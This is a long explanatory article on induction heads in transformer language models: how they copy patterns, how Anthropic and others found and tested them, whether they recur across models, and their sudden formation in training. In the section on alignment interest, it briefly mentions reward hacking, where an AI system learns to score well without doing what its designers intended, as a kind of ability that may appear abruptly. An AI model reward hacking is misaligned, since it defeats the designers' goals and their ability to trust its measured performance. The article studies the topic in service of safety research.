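# Induction heads as the model case for mechanistic interpretability and AI alignment

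## What is an induction head, and why do newcomers to the field study it first?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and almost every other large language model. It continues patterns from earlier in the text. When the current word has appeared before, the head finds what followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict the same thing again. For example, if a story has mentioned Alex Hart, an induction head raises the probability of "Hart" the next time "Alex" appears. Induction heads form during training, without anyone programming them in.

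*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the first account of how induction heads work. The researchers were at the AI company Anthropic, working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers in this field hope that reading a model's internals could help them explain its unsafe behaviour and perhaps anticipate problems in future, more powerful models.

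People cite induction heads, the field's favourite success, as evidence that separately trained models form the same internal parts, that a sudden gain in ability has a cause researchers can find inside the model, and that this kind of analysis can help make the most advanced systems safe. How well induction heads support these large claims depends on what exactly they do and how researchers know it.

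### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because layers only add to the vector, whatever an early layer added stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

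Two sorts of component do the reading and writing. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it can't move anything from one token to another. (MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which matters later.) Attention heads do the moving. A head decides which earlier positions to look at, and copies information from them to the current one. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, a head computes

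output at i = Σ_j A(i,j) · W_OV x_j, where A(i,j) = softmax over j of (x_i^T W_QK x_j).

The sum runs over positions up to and including i, since these models can't attend to later positions. The matrix W_QK determines where the head attends. Position i supplies a "query", position j supplies a "key", and the score measures how well they match. The matrix W_OV determines what the head writes once it attends there. Researchers call these halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and can study each separately.

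Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A model that gave that token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11 nats. Ablation means removing a component's output while the model runs to see what gets worse.

The term "in-context learning" has two meanings that people often confuse. In the better-known sense, a model sees a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and then does the task on a new case with no change to its weights. In the other sense, the model predicts better late in a text than early in it, because it has more text to go on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two senses and uses the second, measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th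 token than at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary and that the measure doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. For example, a model can score well by picking up on recurring names, which is very different from learning a task.

### Two heads and a repeated name

The tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines* uses the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which should continue with "Hart". Suppose the tokenizer splits this text into eight tokens. Two attention heads in different layers work together to produce the right answer.

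The first is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one step back and writes into the residual stream which token it found there:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her | nothing useful |
| 2 | name | preceded by "Her" |
| 3 | was | preceded by "name" |
| 4 | Alex | preceded by "was" |
| 5 | Hart | preceded by "Alex" |
| 6 | . | preceded by "Hart" |
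| 7 | When | preceded by "." |
| 8 | Alex | preceded by "When" |

The second is the induction head itself, in a later layer. At position 8, its query is effectively "Alex". Its keys come from the right-hand column, where the only match is at position 5, so the head attends to "Hart". Its OV circuit then copies that token, raising the logit of "Hart" as the next token.

The head skips position 4, even though the token there is "Alex", because the key at that position encodes the previous token, "was". Every key is shifted by one place in this way, so a search for the current token finds the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

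Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition: a later head chooses where to attend by reading, on the attended side, what an earlier head wrote. The algebra is short. After the first layer, the residual stream at position j contains the encoding of its own token, E t_j, and also the previous-token head's contribution, W_prev E t_(j−1), where W_prev is that head's OV matrix. Put the second piece into the induction head's attention score and out comes

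score(i,j) = t_i^T (E^T W_QK W_prev E) t_(j−1).

The bracket is one enormous table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The head performs induction if the entries are large where the two tokens are the same. Nothing in the table concerns Alex or Hart in particular, which is why the rule works for pairs of tokens the model has never seen together. (Heads can also compose in two other ways. An earlier head's output can feed a later head's query, or it can feed the value, meaning the content that the later head copies.)

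A model with a single layer of attention can't do any of this, however many heads it has. In the first layer, x_j holds only the token at position j and its place in the text. The attention score from "Alex" to "Hart" is therefore the same whether the word before "Hart" was "Alex" or "Captain". A one-layer model can instead memorise that certain tokens tend to go together. Elhage and colleagues found many skip-trigrams in such models, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most of these rules are a crude form of copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to, and they attended to tokens that would plausibly come next given the statistics of the training data.

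One odd side effect of this crudeness is that a single head promoting both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because separate tables determine where the head attends and what it writes. An induction head uses the text in its context, so it doesn't need a stock of likely phrases.

### How Anthropic found it, and how the definition changed

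Elhage and colleagues began by training transformers far simpler than commercial models, with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention, so that they could multiply the weights out into separate paths from input to output and inspect each one. In a two-layer model, they measured how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. Most heads hardly interacted, but a group of second-layer heads had keys that drew on one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token.

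That gave them a hypothesis, which they tested in two ways. First, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The text had no grammar or meaning, yet the suspected heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Second, they checked the weights. If the theory is right, the matching table must favour identical tokens and the OV circuit must favour copying. They used a summary statistic based on eigenvalues, which measures roughly whether a matrix tends to map tokens to themselves, and every induction head scored at the extreme end for both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had picked the heads for their strong composition. They argue convincingly that strong composition gave no reason to expect composition of the matching kind.

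Chris Olah, who discovered induction heads, later reported a bug in the software behind the composition diagram. The code used an invalid algebraic shortcut, and the resulting measure happened to respond strongly to the induction pattern and filter out other links. In the corrected figure, the connection to the previous-token head is still as important, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is real, but it is the minimal version, and even this toy model used a more complicated one.

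Olsson and colleagues wanted to look for induction heads in models with many layers and with MLPs, where tracing weights in this way is much harder. They also admitted that the earlier definition was vague and covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. So they defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that next token's probability.

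The test uses random tokens because, on ordinary text such as a newspaper article, a simpler copying head would look much like an induction head. Such a head, of the kind found in one-layer models, attends to words that are plausible next words. In random text no next token is more plausible than another, so only the repetition can guide attention.

A drawback of the new definition is that a head can meet it without anyone knowing how the head works inside. A head can also meet one of the two requirements much better than the other. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues report a head that scored 0.85 on attending to the right place but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that later layers process its output further.

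### The standard exercise

Anyone can now repeat the test on a public model. Take N random tokens, write them out twice, and run the model on all 2N. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the usual score for a head as

I = (1/(N−1)) · Σ a(i, i−N+1), with i running from N+1 to 2N−1,

where a(i,j) is the attention from position i to position j. With N = 5 the text is A B C D E A B C D E. The second A is at position 6, and 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, the position of the first B. The second B, at position 7, should attend to position 3, which holds C. The second D, at position 9, should attend to E at position 5. That makes four terms, hence the N−1. (The final E drops out because the token after the first E belongs to the second copy.) A perfect induction head scores 1. With N = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would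 score about 0.014, so the real thing is hard to miss.

The loss gives a second check, this time on the whole model. If the tokens come uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257, no predictor can average below ln(50,257), about 10.8 nats, on the first copy. A model trained on real text will do somewhat worse because it gives extra probability to sensible continuations, while the actual tokens are random. The first token of the second copy is just as unpredictable. After that, a model with working induction heads can use the first copy to predict each token, so the loss drops sharply.

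Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers before leaving the company, wrote a free software library called TransformerLens for this sort of work. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs the exercise on GPT-2 Small with 50 random tokens repeated once. The loss goes, in Nanda's words, "from terrible to very good at the halfway point". The notebook then averages each head's attention 49 places back and displays all 144 heads as a grid, where head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) stands out. Users can run the test on another model by changing the model's name, and the notebook does so with DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half the layers. The notebook draws its tokens from only 9,000 vocabulary entries, so a predictor given that range could lower its loss on the first copy to ln(9,000), about 9.1 nats.

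A high score shows where a head attends, but testing whether the model relies on that head requires disabling it. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a notebook for Google's Penzai library, does both steps on a larger model. Gemma handles uniformly random tokens poorly, so the notebook uses a string of 20 random digits, written twice. The model gives the correct digit a probability of around 5–10% on the first pass, about the same as random guessing. Four digits into the second pass, that rises to 80–100%. The notebook then disables the ten highest-scoring heads by forcing them to attend to the start of the text, and the model loses most of its ability to repeat the string. Disabling just four particular heads is enough to stop the copying, and restoring any one of them brings it back. Because of this redundancy, someone who disables only one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none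 of them matters.

In the same notebook, disabling the ten heads also made the model worse at repeating other digit strings and, to a lesser degree, lists of random words. It had very little effect on repeated ordinary sentences, including a shout that the west palace gate has fallen. Some other mechanism presumably handles those. The notebook presents this as a quick demonstration on a handful of examples, but it suggests that induction heads don't do all of a model's repeating.

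Bajaj and colleagues ran a more systematic ablation on four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. Several of the models gave that word the highest probability. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, its probability was 0.0042 with the highest-scoring head removed and 0.0002 with the top hundred removed. Removing a hundred random heads usually raised the probability. These probabilities are tiny, presumably because one repeated word is poor evidence that the whole list is repeating.

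### Where people learn it

A newcomer in 2026 is likely to encounter induction heads. ARENA, a London machine-learning bootcamp for people who want to work on AI safety, put "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" in the first full week of its October–November 2026 course, right after TransformerLens. ARENA's report on its January–February course lists induction heads too. They stayed on the syllabus when steering vectors and "pragmatic interpretability" replaced superposition (a theory of how models pack many concepts into few dimensions) and sparse autoencoders (a tool for unpacking those concepts). BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a course unit built on ARENA's material, includes induction heads among its main resources and makes several other famous circuits optional.

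Universities teach the same papers. In the February lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) has students trace computations through transformers of zero, one and then two layers, the order Elhage and colleagues follow. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University has a teaching chapter on induction heads. A separate Bau Lab course lists the 2021 paper only as supplementary reading, with the note "dense but foundational".

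There is a small amount of material for self-study, much of it by Nanda. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda reads through the 2022 paper on video with the teacher Charles Frye, and the podcast AXRP (2023) has a long interview with Nanda on transformer circuits and induction heads. Anthropic published exercises in which students write the weights of attention heads by hand, which is probably the best test of whether they understand K-composition. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* include a Head Detector notebook that automatically finds several common types of head. The same page recommends the Exploratory Analysis Demo after the main demo, but it covers a different circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to predict the recipient's name in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other.

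### Why this example

Part of the appeal is that researchers can explain the mechanism in terms of the model's weights. Earlier studies of attention mostly recorded which tokens heads attended to and matched the patterns to grammar. Attention patterns alone would show one head attending from "Alex" to "Hart" and another attending one token back, but not that the first head depends on the second. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, also counts the induction circuit as "end-to-end" because it runs from the input tokens to the model's prediction. The curve detectors that researchers had earlier found in image models end in a neuron in the middle of the network, so researchers still have to work out how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

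The result is also easier to reproduce than almost any other about the insides of neural networks. A student with a laptop can find induction heads in a real model within minutes, watch the loss fall, then delete the heads and watch it rise again.

Induction heads would not have become famous without their connection to in-context learning, the ability that drew so much attention to GPT-3 in 2020. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, partly because they form at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve during training. Their firmest evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where almost all of the in-context learning, in the sense of lower loss late in a text, appeared to come from induction heads. For small models with MLP layers, they called the ablation evidence only suggestive that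 induction heads are the main mechanism. They did no ablations on their full-scale models and rated the evidence there as mainly correlational.

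## Do all language models form induction heads, and use them for the same work?

Anthropic's researchers worked out the induction circuit in a two-layer toy model. Their findings are useful for understanding GPT or Claude only if the same circuits recur across models, a claim known as universality. Olsson and colleagues repeat an analogy from earlier work on image models. If every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. Researchers would likewise have to pick a few important language models if each had its own unrelated circuits, study each from scratch, and start again whenever a company released a new one.

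"All language models have induction heads" can mean that every model contains heads that behave the same way on repeated text, that those heads work by the same mechanism, or that models rely on them for the same tasks. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### The behaviour is almost everywhere

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer toy models without MLP layers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads. However, Anthropic trained each model only once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. The results are good evidence that model size has little effect on whether induction heads form, but weaker evidence about what happens with other data or other random initializations.

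Outsiders have since filled much of that gap. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same test to GPT-2 and the open GPT-Neo family and found likely induction heads in both. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows the induction score of every head in about 40 open models, some of which Nanda trained for the purpose. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head.

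Induction heads form at different depths in different models. In Anthropic's small attention-only models they formed in the last layer, while in its 24-layer and 40-layer models most of them formed in the first half of the network. Researchers therefore have to search for them separately in each model.

Induction heads are probably so common because text is so repetitive. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier copy of the same pair of tokens. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model but left those tokens out of the training loss. A quarter of the way through training, it could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens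 left out. It also ended up with fewer and weaker induction heads. So the heads form because copying helps a model predict ordinary training data, and the transformer architecture alone doesn't make them inevitable.

In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) looked for induction heads in SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and short units of recorded sound. They listed the 50 heads that did the most induction-style matching on speech and the 50 that did the most on text. The lists shared 25 heads, leaving 25 specific to speech and 25 specific to text. This shows that a model's "induction heads" can be a different set of heads depending on the input. It isn't quite a case of induction heads forming independently in a new medium, because SpiritLM's developers started from Llama-2-7B, a text model that already had them.

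### The same score can hide a different mechanism

The induction score measures where a head attends, but a head can attend to the right position through more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which they call "pointer arithmetic". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both mechanisms.

Take "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" again. The standard route relies on the label that the previous-token head left on "Hart", at position 5. On the second route, an earlier head called a duplicate-token head attends from the second "Alex", at position 8, back to the first, at position 4, and copies the *position* into the residual stream at 8. The induction head then shifts that number forward by one and attends to position 5. Here the earlier head has changed the later head's query, whereas on the standard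 route it changes the key. (Researchers call this Q-composition.)

The standard route selects a position j where t_(j−1) = t_i. The second route finds an earlier position p where t_p = t_i, then selects j = p + 1. Both always select the same j, so a perfect head of either kind scores 1 on repeated random tokens. Disabling the previous-token head would distinguish them, because it would break the standard route but not the second.

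GPT-2 could use the second route because it adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start. The Anthropic models didn't, so they couldn't have used it. GPT-2 seems to have both routes. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a standard connection, in which a previous-token head in layer 4 feeds head 5 in layer 5, the same head that stands out in Nanda's demonstration. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 Small picks out the recipient's name, also found two duplicate-token heads. The researchers suspected that these heads copy positions but didn't have time for all the checks they wanted.

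The textbook description is incomplete even for induction heads that form by the standard route. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it on two-layer attention-only models by replacing each head's real attention pattern with an idealised one. If the description were complete, the model should perform as well as before. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one step back recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Adding a preference for places where the last two tokens matched recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the head's contribution therefore remains unexplained, in about the simplest model that can have an induction head. In models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues couldn't reverse-engineer the heads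 at all.

The evidence that a mechanism survives changes in model size is more encouraging. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the name-picking circuit, which includes induction heads, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads stopped performing their functions during training and others replaced them, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, and it was similar in small and large models. The Pythia models share an architecture and a dataset, so these are about the most favourable conditions for finding universality.

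Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention heads. It is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba performs induction by a mechanism similar to a transformer's, with slight differences. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs a longer context before induction appears, but the paper compared the model's internal states at matching positions and didn't trace a circuit.

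### The hypothesis that they do most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for the hypothesis that induction heads do most in-context learning, and for the weaker claim that they do some of it:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
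| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from removing heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In the attention-only models, removing an induction head reduced in-context learning, while removing most other heads appeared to increase it. The apparent increase arises because in-context learning is measured as the gap between early and late loss. Removing a head makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, so copying can contribute more later in the text, which widens the gap.

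The researchers did not run this test on the large models because the compute it needs grows faster than the size of the model. Instead, they extrapolated from small models and looked for individual heads that do more than copy. They found some in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head, which passes the random-token test, also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another head handles a made-up classification task, in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ends in a number for that combination. At "January bird", the head mostly attends to the earlier line "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

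These examples suggest fuzzy induction, in which a head matches on something like meaning instead of identical tokens. They make the hypothesis plausible, but a few hand-picked heads can't show what accounts for *most* in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues raised the best alternative themselves. A large model has room for many other kinds of cooperating heads, which might form at the same time as induction heads and together contribute more to in-context learning.

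"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reported a result that gave reason to doubt its in-context learning score. After early training, the score was about 0.4 nats for every model with more than one layer, from the two-layer toys to the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models are far better than two-layer toys at learning a task from examples, so the score must miss most of what people mean by in-context learning.

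### Function-vector heads

If a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, the answer is Cairo. Cairo isn't in the prompt, so a model can't produce it by literal copying. Two research groups had found heads that seem better suited to this task. These function-vector heads carry a summary of the task shown in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

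The test for function-vector heads shuffles the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. It then replaces one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The top 2% of heads by this test hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap. But the two scores are related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model.

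The correlation between induction heads and function-vector heads had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads, which seems to support the hypothesis that induction heads drive few-shot learning. They then repeated the experiment but kept any induction head that was also a top function-vector head. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

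The result reverses on Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score. In models of more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Both papers can be right, because induction heads matter a lot for using earlier text to better predict later text, and much less for learning a task from a few examples.

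The heads a model relies on also depend on its size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reasonably take this as evidence against strong versions of universality, since small and large models in the same family rely on different heads even when trained on the same data.

Pouw and colleagues gave SpiritLM a few sentences with recordings and asked it to speak a new sentence. Removing the top 50 induction heads for speech destroyed its ability to do this, and removing only the 25 speech-specific ones was nearly as damaging. Removing 50 random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that those induction heads matter, but Pouw and colleagues didn't check whether some of them were also function-vector heads, so the experiment can't show that they matter because of induction.

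Many function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training and lose them later, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. If so, a model that barely learns to copy should be bad at learning tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues' copy-suppressed model is close to a direct test of this. On 34 tasks like pairing Egypt with Cairo, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%, apparently because the ordinary model had been getting some of its points by copying answers from the prompt. It also still formed function-vector heads. The test isn't decisive, since the model kept some weak induction heads and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but it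 makes a strict version of the conjecture hard to believe.

The copy-suppressed model did worse on almost all the tasks where the answer is in the prompt and the two models clearly differed. Its in-context learning score also got worse during training, even as it learned to do the other tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that copying can't predict, the gap between the two models disappeared. The score Olsson and colleagues used mostly measures copying, so it isn't surprising that copying heads explain most of it.

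### Copying meanings instead of tokens

In the Penzai notebook, Gemma 7B could still repeat ordinary sentences after losing its ten strongest induction heads. This is probably because models have a second set of heads that copy whole words by meaning, as Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

Feucht and colleagues tell heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by using the way tokenizers split uncommon words, so that "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word, a head that copies one token at a time should promote only "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They measured this effect by inserting each head's output into an unrelated context. They call the heads that score highly concept induction heads, and the familiar kind token induction heads. Concept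 heads attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. Few of the strongest concept heads are also among the strongest token heads.

Then they removed each set from Llama-2-7B and gave it lists of ten words to copy, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without its token heads, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still do the other three tasks. Without its concept heads, it could copy nonsense but was much worse at the other three. It could copy English words after either removal, since either kind of head can do this. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a long sentence when asked to repeat it, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form when asked to repeat it.

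Feucht and colleagues think this helps explain Yin and Steinhardt's result, because verbatim copying isn't much use for most few-shot tasks. It also complicates Olsson and colleagues' examples, which included only heads that scored well on random tokens. One of them was a translation head, so a single head can copy both tokens and meanings. But a head that copies only meanings would fail that test, and a survey based on induction scores would miss it. Llama-2, Llama-3 and OLMo-2 all showed the same division of labour, while removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

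### Different models lean on them differently

All these experiments compare attention heads with other attention heads. Saldaña Ulloa also removed MLP layers and measured the damage to a simple copying task. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the best induction head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. An MLP layer is a far larger part of the model than one head, and removing it probably disrupts everything downstream, so the larger drop doesn't show that MLP layers do the copying. A large drop after removing a part is therefore poor evidence that the part is *the* mechanism, and Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction heads are causally involved.

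In the GPT-2 models, the best induction head had a high score, but removing it had little effect. Backup heads may explain this, as they did in Gemma. Across the eight models, those with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest comparison so far, between three models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and was grown by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third ran one block of eight layers twice on each pass. All three had strong induction heads. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest descended from two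 heads in the original four layers.

In all three models, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance, and removing induction heads did more damage to the in-context learning score, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. With 9% of heads removed, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a long text in the grown and looped models, while function-vector heads always mattered more in the ordinary model. The training data was identical, so the difference must come from how the researchers built the models. An engineer who finds induction heads in a new model can be fairly confident how they will handle a repeated string of random tokens, but has to run the ablations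 again to learn what the model uses them for.

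## Does their sudden formation explain sudden gains in ability?

Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. Olsson and colleagues put the event at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or about 1–2% of the way through training for a large model, though their notes on the small models give an earlier range of 1 to 3 billion. They called it a phase change, comparing it to melting ice. In the same window, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The loss curves also showed a small bump, where the loss fell faster than it had just before. Loss curves normally flatten steadily, and these did everywhere else.

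A score of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, as a geometric average). Before the phase change, the ratio was below 1.2, so the models gained little from context beyond the first 50 tokens or so.

The researchers compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became much better at finishing "Dursleys", which recurs throughout the passage. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause exactly this mistake. One paragraph is only an illustration, but it makes coincidence less plausible.

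### What else could explain the jump

The formation of induction heads and the sudden gains in ability may share a cause. In this window, the models might learn more generally how to make a later head use an earlier head's output. If so, other cooperating heads might form alongside induction heads, which is the alternative that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously.

The timing evidence is also coarse for the large models, where it matters most. Anthropic saved 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at every doubling of the training steps. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it contains about one snapshot of each large model. The score stays flat afterwards, but models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so keeping the score constant might require new mechanisms later in training.

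The researchers ruled out some mundane explanations. The jump didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings, though the learning rate in the small models was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier range. Small models trained only on books went through the same phase change.

Their best evidence comes from changing the architecture. Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer models the information about the previous token that their keys normally lack, by blending each key with the one before:

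new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1),

where each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. They called these "smeared keys". In "Alex Hart", the key at "Hart" now contains some of "Alex", so a single head can search for "Alex" and land on "Hart" without any help from a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now have one, and they did. Two-layer models with smeared keys had theirs earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

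This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation, since a general skill of combining layers can't explain a jump in a model with one layer. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, and they showed results for only one and two layers. Because the in-context learning score mostly measures copying, the experiment shows only that a model's copying improves suddenly when it becomes able to copy, not whether more interesting abilities appear during the same period.

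### Why a bump in a loss curve interested alignment researchers

Companies test models for dangerous abilities, but if abilities can appear abruptly, they can infer little about the next model from the results. Olsson and colleagues gave the example of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Earlier work had found that it can emerge in a phase change. If researchers could find the internal cause of one abrupt change, they might learn to watch for others. Olsson and colleagues believed that theirs was the first mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still uses induction heads as its case study of phase transitions.

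The analogy with dangerous abilities has a large gap, though, because people who worry about sudden abilities mostly worry about *scale*. They worry that a much larger model will be able to do something a small one can't, and that nobody will know beforehand at what size the ability appears. GPT-3's arithmetic was the standard example in 2022. Induction heads appear suddenly over *training time*, at a similar point in models of very different sizes, and leave them all with a similar score. So they can't explain why a large model has an ability that a small one lacks, except in the step from one layer to two. One-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because they lack induction heads.

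Grokking is more similar, because it also happens during training. A small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then, often much later, suddenly generalises. But Anthropic's models never saw the same text twice, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorise, and their improvement showed up in the training loss. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that groks modular addition and found that the circuit had been growing gradually long before performance on new examples jumped.

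Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparently sudden gains in ability come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model earns credit for a sum only if it gets all five digits of the answer right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it scores 3%. At 80% it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden improvement in arithmetic. Scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

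The induction jump holds up well against this objection. It is visible as a bump in the loss, which improves with every small gain in the right token's probability. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked four measures in a model with 125 million parameters, including the average rank of the right token among all 50,257 candidates. That rank can improve even while the right token is far from the top, yet it also changed abruptly, at about the same time as the attention scores. Accuracy rose slightly later, since it improves only when the right token reaches first place.

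### Why the change is sudden

The usual explanation for the sudden formation is that an induction head and a previous-token head are each useless without the other, so training does little to form either one first. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer models on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to supply. Their accuracy first stalled at 50%, when the models were guessing between the two labels shown, then jumped to nearly 100%.

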